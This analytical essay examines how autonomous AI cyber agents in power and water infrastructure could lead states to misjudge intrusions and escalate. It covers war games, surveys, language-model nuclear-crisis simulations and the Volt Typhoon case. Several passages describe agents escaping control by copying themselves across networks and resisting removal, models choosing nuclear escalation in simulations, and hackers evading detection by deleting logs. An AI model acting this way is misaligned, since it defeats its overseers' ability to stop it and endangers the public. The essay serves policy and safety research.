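Russian experts disagree about how exposed their country's nuclear command system is to cyber attack. Acton cites three who consider it isolated and probably safe, and another who calls cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats to it. The risk of escalation depends more on which view Russia's leaders believe than on which is correct.

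This argument applies only where civilian and military users share infrastructure, such as a telecoms network that carries warning data or a power line that feeds a command post. Most critical infrastructure is not shared in this way, and a fault at a rural waterworks will not lead a state to fear for its missiles. Outsiders seldom know which systems are shared, and an agent may enter a shared system without detecting that it is shared.

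### What autonomy adds

Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* summarises its authors' March 2026 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The report is about what they call highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, each of which could carry out alone a campaign that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. They thought such agents might be feasible before the end of the decade.

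Dubber and Lazar, in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, reach a similar view by dividing an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to theft or sabotage. In 2025 they found AI tools that could perform every stage but the last largely unaided. The remaining work was to combine the tools and make the planning reliable. The Chinese state hackers who used Claude that year had already automated 80 to 90 per cent of an operation against about thirty targets, according to Just Security.

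The most obvious effect of such agents would be more intrusions. States have had to ration their efforts because skilled hackers are scarce. In the weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, for example, its cyber operations became cruder as it used up what it had prepared. If agents can do the work, a state can maintain many more footholds for the same money, and its rivals will find more of them in any crisis. Buchanan's dilemma would then arise more often, though its logic would stay the same. Better spying could also calm some fears, since a state that can see its neighbour is not mobilising has less reason to expect an attack.

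Autonomy weakens the link between who ran an intrusion and whether they intended it. If human hackers spend months in a foreign grid, their employer's identity is strong evidence that someone ordered them to be there. An AI agent may stray because of a badly worded goal, an enemy's interference or an encounter with other agents, and even the government that runs it may not know which. The government's honest answer to the victim could therefore be worthless. A government that ordered the intrusion can also claim not to know, and the excuse will lose credibility each time someone uses it falsely.

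Apologising may not end the matter either. A state can order its hackers to stop, but it may be unable to stop an agent like the one Dubber and Lazar describe. That agent has copied itself across many networks, with parts of its model on different machines, so that whatever survives can rebuild what defenders remove. If two governments agreed to treat the intrusion as an accident and it then continued, the victim might well conclude that the other side had lied. Threats would not help much. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, note that deterrence needs an opponent who can weigh consequences and change course, and an uncontrolled agent may do neither. The victim can still threaten the state that launched the agent, but that state may be unable to comply.

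Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that such agents would be too brittle to work. They argue that computer traffic is easier for a machine to interpret than a battlefield because it is labeled and follows published formats. The worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. This is a reasonable answer to whether agents could do harm, but brittleness also creates a risk that states will misread an intrusion. If an agent mistakes a hospital's server for its target, the hospital's government still has to interpret the intrusion, even though the attack missed its target.

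A state might also build a "cyber dead hand", an agent that retaliates by itself if the state loses its leaders or its connection to the internet. Small states without nuclear weapons might find this attractive. The trigger would be hard to make safe, because a severed cable or a failed internet exchange can also disconnect a country. In 2025 there was no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous cyber agent.

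The most familiar argument about AI and war concerns speed. Judgements about who is responsible for an intrusion improve with time, but Acton warns that events in a crisis may move too quickly for that. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that Cold War crises in which the great powers backed opposite sides stayed under control partly because leaders had hours to decide, and partly because a patron could deny responsibility for its client while holding it back. They expect autonomous systems to erode both advantages. Generous and colleagues add that AI-assisted harassment below the level of war could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual stages in between. Neither paper measures the effect, and Kempkey and colleagues say they are judging only its direction, not its size.

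How quickly a government must respond to an attack depends on what its leaders stand to lose by waiting, even when the agent acts in seconds. If an agent opens the breakers across a city, the government can still retaliate a month later, when it will know more. Waiting becomes riskier if the agent is still spreading, or if leaders believe the same attack is about to disable their ability to retaliate. An agent's speed therefore makes entanglement much more dangerous but adds little to the danger from an isolated power cut.

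### Agents installed at home

Much of this does not apply to an agent that a grid company installs in its own substation. The agent does not need to be hidden, and the company can explain it or remove it. Dubber and Lazar's account of why agents might escape control begins with states rushing untested weapons into service to frighten one another. A utility may also test its agents too little, but it loses money when its equipment behaves unpredictably, and it has no reason to build an agent that copies itself or resists removal.

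The argument about preparation does carry over to AI agents, in a slightly different form. In 2010 the US Defense Department defined preparation for cyber attack as, among other things, identifying a system's configuration and weaknesses and securing future access to it. A maintenance agent does much the same work for legitimate reasons, so anyone who hijacks it gains both knowledge of the system and access to it. Buchanan and Cunningham think a state that starts preparing only after a crisis has begun is almost certainly too late. If the operator's own agent had already done the preparation, the state might still have time, and defenders would have less warning. Narrow, short-lived permissions reduce this danger, as they do with a stolen password, by limiting what an intruder can reach and for how long.

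The licensed foreign agent falls somewhere in between. The infrastructure operator can remove it more easily than a victim can remove an intruder. But because the supplier answers to a foreign government, it struggles, as a spy would, to promise convincingly that the purpose of the access will never change. A contract, inspection of the logs and the supplier's commercial reputation give that promise some credibility.

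The main effect of agents at home may be on the value of evidence. An unknown agent in a failed substation is a strong sign of attack only if such agents seldom turn up in substations that fail for ordinary reasons. The following figures are invented to illustrate the point. Suppose that 1 per cent of serious outages are hostile, and that investigators find an unknown agent in half of those. Let *r* be the share of innocent outages in which they also find one. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an outage with an unknown agent is hostile:

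P(hostile | agent) = (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + *r* × 0.99)

It is easier to follow as a count. Of 10,000 outages, 100 are hostile and 9,900 are innocent.

| Innocent outages in which an unknown agent turns up (*r*) | Hostile outages with an agent | Innocent outages with an agent | Chance that an outage with an agent is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | about 50 | about 50% |
| 5% | 50 | 495 | about 9% |
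| 20% | 50 | 1,980 | about 2.5% |
| 50% | 50 | 4,950 | 1% |

While agents are rare, finding one after an outage raises the probability of attack from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. If agents are found in a fifth of innocent outages, the probability rises only to about 2.5 per cent, and in the last row finding one does not change it. A government therefore has less reason to be alarmed by an agent once agents are common, but its officials have to notice that this has happened. If they still treated an unknown agent as an even chance of attack when the true figure was 2.5 per cent, they would overestimate the danger twentyfold.

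Widespread deployment also makes it easier for real attackers to hide. If the country can carry out 100 thorough investigations, it can examine every suspicious outage in the first row and find all 50 attackers. In the third row there are 2,030 suspicious outages, and if it picks 100 at random it will find two or three of the attackers.

A crisis changes leaders' starting estimate of how many outages are hostile. If they have good reason to think that 10 per cent now are, finding an unknown agent raises the probability that an outage is hostile to about 22 per cent even where agents are common, and to about 92 per cent where they are rare. The increase is reasonable if the 10 per cent estimate is, but that estimate comes from the leaders' view of their rival, which a crisis distorts.

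A register of legitimate agents would reduce the number of false alarms but make the remaining ones more convincing. Suppose it accounts for 95 per cent of the innocent agents in the third row and none of the hostile ones. Investigators are left with 50 hostile agents and 99 innocent ones, so they can find attackers far more easily. But as far as investigators can tell, each of those 99 innocent agents now has about a one in three chance of being hostile, up from one in forty. The register would also miss any attacker who had taken over a registered agent.

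Investigators of an accidental outage might find a foreign state's covert AI agent that had nothing to do with the failure. For example, an old transformer fails, and the search for a cause uncovers the agent. A minister would find it hard to believe that the two were unconnected. The more covert access states have to one another's grids, the more often this coincidence will occur.

### Why cyber operations have seldom escalated

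The record of cyber conflict is fairly peaceful, which counts against the theories that predict danger. Valeriano and Maness (2014), in *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11*, found cyber conflict in only 20 of 126 active rivalries, and it was limited in both severity and frequency. In a later paper for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen discuss American operations against North Korean missile tests. The operations failed to stop the missile programme, but they showed what the United States could do and did not lead to a wider conflict. NotPetya, which Russia released in 2017, did some $10 billion of damage around the world, yet no government treated it as grounds for war.

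Borghard and Lonergan argue in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* that cyber attacks rarely lead to escalation because cyber tools are poorly suited to it. A state that suffers a cyber attack may lack suitable access to its enemy's networks to retaliate. Even with access, the effects are uncertain and often small. Leaders also hesitate to use their access because doing so may reveal it and cause them to lose it. They could bomb the attacker instead, but cyber attacks have rarely done enough damage to justify that.

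Ambiguity can also help keep the peace, because a leader who is not sure what an intruder wanted, or who sent it, has a respectable reason to do nothing. Buchanan and Cunningham suggest that moderates in a government could use this doubt to build support for restraint, and that a state with several enemies may hold back for fear of punishing the wrong one. A government that wants to avoid a fight can also keep an intrusion secret, which it could not do if a power station were bombed. It may also take a rival's choice of a cyber operation as a sign that the rival wants to stay below the threshold of war.

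Many effects of cyberattacks are also temporary. Operators can restore service by reloading software and closing breakers, though not quickly if an attack has wrecked large transformers. Many plants also have mechanical safeguards, such as pressure relief valves, that no program can override. In *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy*, Lonergan accepts that an attack might paralyse large networks or a whole sector of an economy for a time, but contrasts this with wars that continue to destroy entire cities. She argues that cyber operations can limit the risk of conflict as much as increase it.

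The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge has argued from historical cases that new weapons seldom force leaders to escalate, and more often speed up or enable an escalation caused by policy. On this view, a government that used an AI agent in its power grid as a reason for war would probably have found another reason without it.

The record is strongest for ordinary times. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that cyber operations release pressure while relations are fairly calm, because states can use them in place of something worse, but that they can become destabilising in an acute crisis. The record cannot settle the claim about crises because it includes too few of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 independent incidents have passed without a war. We could then say with 95 per cent confidence that the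 chance of war from each is below about 1 per cent. If only five of those incidents happened during a severe crisis between nuclear powers, the same calculation would show only that the chance of war from each incident in such a crisis is below about 45 per cent. Severe crises are certainly rarer than ordinary times. In 2020 Buchanan and Cunningham could find no severe crisis between the United States and either China or Russia since those countries had acquired cyber weapons. Russia's war in Ukraine has since provided a harder test, and cyber operations there have not brought Russia and NATO to war.

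The main reply to the sceptics comes from Just Security, which doubts that agents would show the restraint of past operations, which people ran and could pause or abort. The worry is that an operation could spread too far, or look like an attack on nuclear command systems, before anyone can explain it. Just Security does not think that agents will make states more willing to escalate on purpose.

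Borghard and Lonergan's explanation weakens if agents work as their designers hope. A state with many easily gained footholds is more likely to have one ready when it wants to retaliate, and it will mind less about losing it. Larger attacks would also make a military response easier to justify. These changes affect what an attacker can do and how freely it acts, but they leave the victim's reasons for restraint mostly intact, because war is still ruinous, ambiguity still lets the victim avoid escalating, and engineers can still restore most of what an attack interrupts.

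NotPetya also counts against the reply. Nobody could control it after its release, and it spread far beyond Ukraine, even to Russian companies, yet governments responded with public blame and sanctions. So a loss of control does not by itself lead to war, even when the damage is enormous. But the victims had months to work out what had happened, and most were not in a military confrontation with Russia. The reply is therefore persuasive for agents that get into military or shared systems during a crisis, and much less so for agents that cause damage in peacetime.

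Losing the restraint of foreign hackers when software replaces them has almost no bearing on agents that operators install in their own country's infrastructure, because those agents' behaviour never depended on it. For a domestic agent, the restraint that matters is that of the government investigating an outage, which has to decide how much an unfamiliar account proves.

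## What war games, surveys and model tests found

A government that finds an unfamiliar AI agent after a power cut has to decide whether it has been attacked and then how to respond. Researchers have put officials, students, members of the public and language models into broadly similar crises, changing one detail at a time to see what difference it makes. Most of these researchers tell participants that an attack has taken place and ask for a response, so their results are better evidence of when states would retaliate than of how often states would misjudge whether they had been attacked.

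### Attacks on power plants and trains

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider wanted to know whether people respond to the damage an attack does or to the means of attack. They surveyed almost 1,100 Americans through an online labour market and gave each a description of an attack on critical infrastructure. Schneider (2018), in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, lists nine versions, all about an American power plant. The attacker used a computer, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon, and the attack caused economic damage, loss of life or radioactive fallout.

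In a survey Kreps and Schneider describe in an article for Good Authority, a political science site, 42 per cent of respondents supported airstrikes in response to a cyberattack that had killed thousands of people. The figure was 55 per cent after a conventional attack and 62 per cent after a nuclear attack.

They offer several explanations for the gap. No cyberattack had directly killed anyone at the time, so respondents may have struggled to picture one that killed thousands. A hacker is also harder to identify than a bomber, and deaths from a failed grid or water supply would come days later. If respondents were reluctant because they couldn't picture such an attack, a real one might end that reluctance.

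Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, assigned 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel to five groups. Four of the groups watched a professionally made television news report about a terrorist attack on a railway, carried out by either cyber or conventional means. In the lethal version, a train derailed, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In the nonlethal version, the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. When nobody died, viewers supported retaliation less after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack, but when passengers were killed, they supported it just as strongly after either.

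The two studies have conflicting findings on lethal attacks, and their designs differ in too many ways to show why. One used text and the other video, one surveyed a single country and the other three, and only Shandler and colleagues presented the attackers as terrorists. Both found that people hold back after a cyberattack that does only financial damage. People would probably show the same restraint if an agent altered two settings on a substation controller while the power stayed on, but they might not if it shut down a hospital's ventilators.

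People also choose force less often when they have other options. In The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), 800 online respondents chose among several responses to a cyber crisis. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent an escalatory offensive response. In war games that accompanied the survey, players representing Beijing tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other countries. Kreps and Schneider asked whether people supported airstrikes, not which of several responses they preferred, so their 42 per cent is not comparable with the 18 per cent here.

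Online respondents do not decide whether a country goes to war, though Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin note in *Responding to Uncertainty* that public support may encourage a government to fight and public opposition can restrain it. Unlike the respondents, a minister would have secret intelligence, advisers and some responsibility for the consequences. Kreps and Schneider mention evidence from crisis war games that American decision-makers are more likely to ignore a cyberattack than to answer it with military force.

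### Would anyone believe that a machine did it?

Everyone in these surveys knew that the event was an attack. Shandler and colleagues cite a study by Jardine and Porter in which doubt about who carried out an attack severely reduced public support for retaliation. That supports the sceptics' point that ambiguity can favour restraint.

Anger may weaken this effect. In the railway experiment, anger explained support for retaliation better than anxiety or a sense of threat did. Shandler and colleagues also cite research showing that angry people may want to punish someone who merely resembles the attacker, even when they are unsure who was responsible. During a crisis, the rival state would be an obvious target.

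A victim may also be fairly sure who attacked it even though the attacker denies involvement. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, tested this situation on cadets at the US Military Academy. They compared open attacks with deniable ones, in which the attacker used cyber operations or a proxy such as an allied militia. The cadets were more likely to want to escalate after a deniable attack, but they chose milder forms of retaliation. Cadets know more about military force than most survey respondents, but they have no experience advising a cabinet.

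A government that blames its own AI agent for an intrusion is making a denial of this sort, whether or not it is telling the truth. No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether a rival would believe it. The closest evidence comes from studies of individuals and gives some reason to think a rival might.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. On average, they gave the AI a blame score of 78 and the user 45. People can evidently accept that a machine chose a harmful method by itself. But the participants knew from the story that the user's instruction was harmless, whereas a minister would have only the rival's word for it. They also gave the user a score well above zero, even though the instruction was innocent.

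A state that uses a proxy, like one that blames an AI agent, claims that someone else made the decision. Sukin and Hedgecock describe surveys by Scott Williamson in which people blamed a state less if it had acted through a proxy, but wanted equally forceful retaliation against the proxy. A victim can bomb a militia's camp without attacking its sponsor's territory, but the computers an AI agent runs on may be in its owner's country or in a third country that had nothing to do with the intrusion. Retaliation against the agent could therefore spread the conflict.

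People may stay angry even after a believable explanation. In survey experiments, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong evidence that harming a country can make its people more determined to resist, and some signs that this was because of honour, vengeance and reputation. Peace Science Digest's *Threatened or Actual Harm Can Provoke an Adversary Rather Than Coerce Them* (2022) adds that intentional and disrespectful acts are the most likely to provoke, but minor or unintentional acts still can.

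### Access to a rival's nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes the largest war game on hidden access, which concerned nuclear forces. The researchers ran it twelve times, at locations including the US Naval War College, Thailand, Norway and Argentina, with a total of 580 players in 115 teams. More than half the players had at least fifteen years of professional experience, and about a sixth were experts on nuclear weapons. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

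The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some teams had access to the neighbour's nuclear command system that would probably let them stop it from launching its weapons. Some learned from intelligence reports that the neighbour had the same kind of access to theirs. Every team then planned a response to a first crisis, in which the neighbour stirred up an uprising and claimed a border region. Nearly all also responded to a second, in which the neighbour invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

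| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Planned a cyberattack on the neighbour's nuclear command, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had access, neighbour did not | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Both had access | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Neighbour had access, team did not | 28% | a little over 30% for these two groups | 0% |
| Neither had access | 28% | (see above) | 0% |

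No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. If the four groups were about equal in size, the differences in alerts could easily be chance, since a gap that large between teams with and without access would appear about one time in five even if access made no difference. But roughly nine teams later used nuclear weapons, all of them with access to the neighbour's system, and chance would produce such a split only about three times in a thousand.

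Discovering the neighbour's access made teams more careful, which is close to the opposite of what the theory of inadvertent escalation predicts. Among players whose state was vulnerable and had no access of its own, 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability had encouraged nuclear restraint. Some explained they were not sure their weapons would work.

Teams with access of their own were bolder. Players tended to trust the access and play down the vulnerability, although the researchers had described both in almost the same uncertain terms. In the second crisis, 43 teams planned campaigns to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included a cyberattack on its command system. Nearly half of the 39 also included other military action. The teams in the lower half of the table that planned a cyberattack had to invent the means,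 because the researchers had given them none.

The result suggests that when states hide AI agents in each other's infrastructure, an agent may affect the state that planted it more than the state that finds it. A government that believes it can black out its rival's capital might take risks it would otherwise avoid, and it might be wrong about what the agent can do. But nobody has repeated the game with a power grid, and losing a grid for a week is much less frightening than losing a nuclear deterrent.

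To protect themselves, many vulnerable teams gave lower-level commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons, or proposed to automate the launch. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on the command system. Under that order, a software fault that looked like a cyberattack could have started a nuclear war.

The game had no live opponent, so teams never saw how the neighbour would respond to their plans. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the access unrealistically powerful. They say such a tool would be unlikely to work unless a state had built a highly centralised command system with few backups. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a later theoretical paper, develops this point, arguing that centralised networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex networks that serve several purposes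 make inadvertent escalation more likely. More important for the question of misreading, the vulnerable teams' own intelligence service told them exactly what the neighbour's access could do, so they did not have to work out whether it was for spying or sabotage.

Despite the restraint in these games and surveys, the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* argues that academic research gives no basis for confidence that cyber operations calm a crisis or even leave it unchanged. This is too dismissive of the evidence on public attitudes, but it is a fair warning about crises between nuclear powers, where one large game with an artificial scenario cannot make up for the lack of real cases.

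### Language models in command

In the games above, people made the decisions. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND war game in which both sides also had autonomous military systems, whose speed led to inadvertent escalation. The report recommends that planners evaluate whether new systems could cause escalation and play out more scenarios. A single game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen. Weapons meeting at sea or in the air also have little in common with software that schedules repairs.

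Researchers have since let language models make the decisions themselves. Rivera and colleagues drew attention to the subject in 2024, when they had several models, now long out of date, play the governments of rival countries. The models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and on rare occasions used nuclear weapons.

The best-known recent study, Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) from King's College London, put leading models in charge of rival states in simulated nuclear crises. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), the models resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. In August another team published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which extends such tests to arms control and decisions about whether to acquire nuclear weapons.

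The rules of a simulation can produce some of its violence. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises a simulated-crisis study, apparently Payne's, for how it handled accidents. Once a state had announced that it was considering nuclear weapons, each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going wrong. Over ten such actions, the chance of at least one accident would be 40 to 80 per cent. Every accident made the action more severe, by one to three steps on a scale with only nine stages left before full-scale nuclear war. Real accidents can also make an action weaker, as when a missile fails to launch. As the critique's title indicates, accidents caused twice as many full-scale wars in the study as the models' own decisions did.

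The same rules created a small case of misreading, because the state that had the accident learned that it was unintended, while its opponent saw only the more severe action. Researchers could compare games in which the first state admits the accident with games in which it keeps quiet, to test whether one model treats another's claim of an accident as true. People might judge the claim differently, since Lamparth and colleagues found in 2024 that language models and human experts behaved differently in the same kind of war game.

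The 95 per cent figure describes models playing presidents, and it doesn't show that a similar model working on a power grid is likely to start a war. A model playing a president receives a description of a crisis and must choose from a set of moves, some of which are acts of war. A maintenance agent receives a repair job and permission to change certain equipment. It might open the wrong breaker, but it doesn't control missiles, and nobody asks it to interpret a rival's troop movements. If it makes a mistake, people then have to interpret what happened. Researchers can use simulated crises to study how a government might respond if it let a model advise it or decide for it, but not to estimate how often the maintenance agent will make the mistake.

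The two roles could overlap if a ministry, short of time, asked a language model to read a substation's logs and judge whether a foreign state was responsible. The model would not choose the response, but a confident wrong answer could determine it. To test this, researchers would need to give models the records of known accidents and known attacks, and count how often they mistook an accident for an attack or an attack for an accident. Simulated crises instead measure which moves a model tends to choose.

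### Planning attacks on water and power systems

In October 2026 the security company Frenos published tests of ten AI models on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. The models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps to a given objective. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts to build a complete attack plan.

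| Models | Successful attack plans |
|---|---|
| Three best models | roughly 90% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) | 36.2% |
| Strongest American open-weight model | 5.2% |

The models' scores varied widely. A low score may mean that a model lacked the skill, or that its safeguards made it refuse. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests or find out which explanation is right. The company also sells protection against attacks like these. Harry Thomas, its chief technology officer, thinks the scores could be too low because the researchers guided the models with fairly simple software.

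A successful plan in these tests doesn't show how often an agent would get into a working plant, or change a pump's speed once it was there. A single round of tests also can't establish how fast the models are improving, although Sabin's sources have no doubt that they are. Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin says that agents can already explore a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alarms.

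Sabin also reports that industrial systems can be so sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands that even a failed attack could disrupt them. An agent therefore does not need to be good at sabotage to cause an outage. An agent sent by a foreign intelligence service only to map a water network might stop a pump by sending its controller a message it could not handle. Engineers who found the foreign agent and the stopped pump could mistake the outage for sabotage, even if the intelligence service truthfully denied intending it. A company's own agent could also stop a pump this way while taking an inventory of the equipment.

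### The nearest test of the whole question

One series of exercises combined AI agents, attacks on critical infrastructure and doubt about who was responsible. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the same scenario four times at RAND, starting in spring 2025. Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former American officials and the rest mostly analysts from RAND and other institutes. They played the president's senior national security advisers during a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who had launched them.

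The participants' advice depended on who or what they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had escaped control and caused the attack, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it.

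This is good evidence that a misjudgement could change what a government does. An American government that blamed China for a stray agent's actions would be preparing to confront the country whose help it most needed. Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming inclined the participants to respond more aggressively, whereas uncertainty about who the attacker was made survey respondents more cautious. Officials facing an unexplained outage would be uncertain about both.

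The participants would take some measures whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted a quick way to find out whether an AI agent's attack was deliberate or accidental. In the second half of the exercise, set a week later, the organisers told them that uncontrolled agents were to blame, so they never had to decide whether to believe a foreign government that said so. Nobody played the Chinese government, and Smith and colleagues do not report how many participants first suspected the wrong culprit.

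The scenario was also far more dramatic than the discovery of one unexplained account. Its agents killed people, spread around the world and took over factories. An agent with standing access to a single substation might only have changed two settings, and the officials who found it would first have to decide whether anything hostile had happened. No published study appears to have tested that case.

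Existing studies provide almost no evidence on the second step of the three-step test. Control-system tests provide evidence about whether agents can cause ambiguous events, while surveys, war games and simulated crises mainly provide evidence about what a government does once it has made up its mind. Surveys can include thousands of people but seldom reach officials. War games can include officials, but only a few at a time. Simulations with language models are easy to repeat, but they show how models behave rather than how officials do. None of these studies measures how often competent officials, given an agent's records and a few hours, would reach the wrong conclusion about the agent.

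A war game could measure this by giving every team the same substation log and asking for a judgement before a response. Half the teams would be told that the agent had standing access, and the other half would be told that its permission covered one repair and expired after forty minutes. In some games, the rival government would admit that the agent was its own but say it had acted outside its instructions. The main obstacle is recruiting enough players. If 20 per cent of the teams told about standing access misjudged the agent, compared with 10 per cent of the other teams, researchers would need about 400 teams to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Schneider and colleagues took two years to run games with 115 teams.

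## How states have reacted to footholds in their infrastructure

For years, governments have found rivals' hackers in their infrastructure and have had to judge what the access was for and how to respond. In the best-documented cases, the hackers were people rather than AI agents, but their access was lasting and its purpose was unclear. These discoveries are therefore the closest real precedent for finding an unexplained AI agent on a substation controller.

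### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers whom the United States and its allies attribute to the Chinese state. In February 2024, American agencies and partners from four allied countries warned about the group in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The hackers had broken into the business networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations on the American mainland and in territories such as Guam, a Pacific island with large US bases. They had kept some of these footholds for at least five years.

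The group typically got in through a flaw in a router or firewall and obtained an administrator's password. It then stayed hidden by relying on valid accounts and tools already installed on the victim's computers, which made its activity look like that of staff. It also deleted selected log entries, and may sometimes have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours because a login at night could set off an alert.

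American agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt equipment in a major crisis or conflict. They inferred this largely from the group's lack of interest in the documents that spies usually take. The hackers instead collected passwords, studied the network and then went quiet, returning to the same organisations for years to check that their access still worked. At one victim they probably copied the password database from three central servers over four years. They also looked for routes from the business network to operational technology, where they tried the manufacturers' default passwords. In one confirmed case they had reached a control system and could have reached a second.

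That conclusion is well supported, since spies have little reason to keep renewing their access to a water company while ignoring its files. But it covers only preparation, and doesn't explain what would lead Beijing to use the access. Some of the evidence, such as the logins during working hours, would also fit a legitimate maintenance agent, but that agent would have an owner to vouch for it and no legitimate reason to crack the passwords of everyone in the company.

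The United States responded mainly by exposing the hackers and removing them. In May 2023, it and its allies published the hackers' methods. The FBI then obtained a court order and deleted the group's software from hundreds of American routers that the hackers were using to disguise their traffic. When the agencies issued their warning in February 2024, the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that the hackers were positioning themselves to cause "real-world harm" to Americans in a conflict, according to The Record. China's foreign ministry denied any involvement and blamed a criminal ransomware group.

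Chinese officials reportedly took a different line in private. *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025) recounts a Wall Street Journal report about a half-day meeting in Geneva in December 2024. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at China's foreign ministry, indicated there that the intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the same newspaper's account from a former US official, who said the remarks were indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but that most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning. SecurityWeek adds that the Americans were startled and concluded that China wanted to scare the United States away from involvement in a conflict over Taiwan. All three accounts rely on the Journal's anonymous sources.

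If the delegation understood Wang correctly, China was using the footholds as a threat as well as preparing to attack through them. A threat only works if the other side knows about it, which gives a state a reason to admit to an intrusion that it would otherwise deny. China also had little to lose by admitting it, because the United States had already exposed the group. Still, only "most" of the delegation took his remarks as an admission, even though they were all in the room. An indirect message that suits diplomats in peacetime could easily be misunderstood during a crisis.

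The conflict did not visibly grow. The American and Chinese governments kept talking, and their presidents held a summit in November 2026. American officials believed that China was preparing to sabotage U.S. water and power systems and still did not respond with force, so this case is stronger evidence of restraint than a case of ordinary spying would be.

### Russia, China and Ukraine

The United States has found Russian hackers in its energy companies too. In March 2018 it announced that they had been breaking in since at least 2016, and the same day imposed sanctions on Russian individuals and organisations, partly for these intrusions. In June 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States was placing potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid, which it had been probing since at least 2012. Officials told the newspaper that the code was partly a warning and partly preparation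 to strike if a major conflict broke out. American agencies later judged that Volt Typhoon was preparing for a conflict in much the same way.

Russia's public reaction was mild. The Kremlin's spokesman called a cyberwar against Russia a hypothetical possibility and said that Russian agencies were already countering foreign attacks on the economy. President Trump denied the report, and he and President Putin met at a summit in Japan two weeks later. Russia may already have known about the access. If so, it learned little from the report except that Americans were willing to discuss the access.

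However, the calm may be misleading. If the report was accurate, the United States had responded to Russian footholds by adding more of its own, and neither government would have announced that as retaliation. Anyone who counts only sanctions and public accusations would miss this kind of growth, which fits the security dilemma that Buchanan described.

In October 2025, China made a similar accusation against the US National Security Agency. It said the agency had hacked the National Time Service Center, which generates the standard time that Chinese telecoms, finance and power systems rely on. According to China's Ministry of State Security, the agency stole data from staff members' phones in 2022, used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers in 2023, and deployed 42 hacking tools between August 2023 and June 2024. The ministry said the agency had also tried to gain the ability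 to disable a ground-based timing system. The ministry inferred preparation for sabotage partly from the choice of target, as the American agencies had done with Volt Typhoon.

The ministry said it had helped the centre cut off the intruders and strengthen its defences. The American embassy did not address the accusation directly, and called China the most active cyber threat to the United States. Eleven days after China published the accusation, the two presidents met in South Korea and agreed to ease their trade dispute. By then, sixteen months had passed since the last activity the ministry described. China evidently felt no need to respond publicly at once, and it may have timed the accusation for reasons unrelated to the intrusion.

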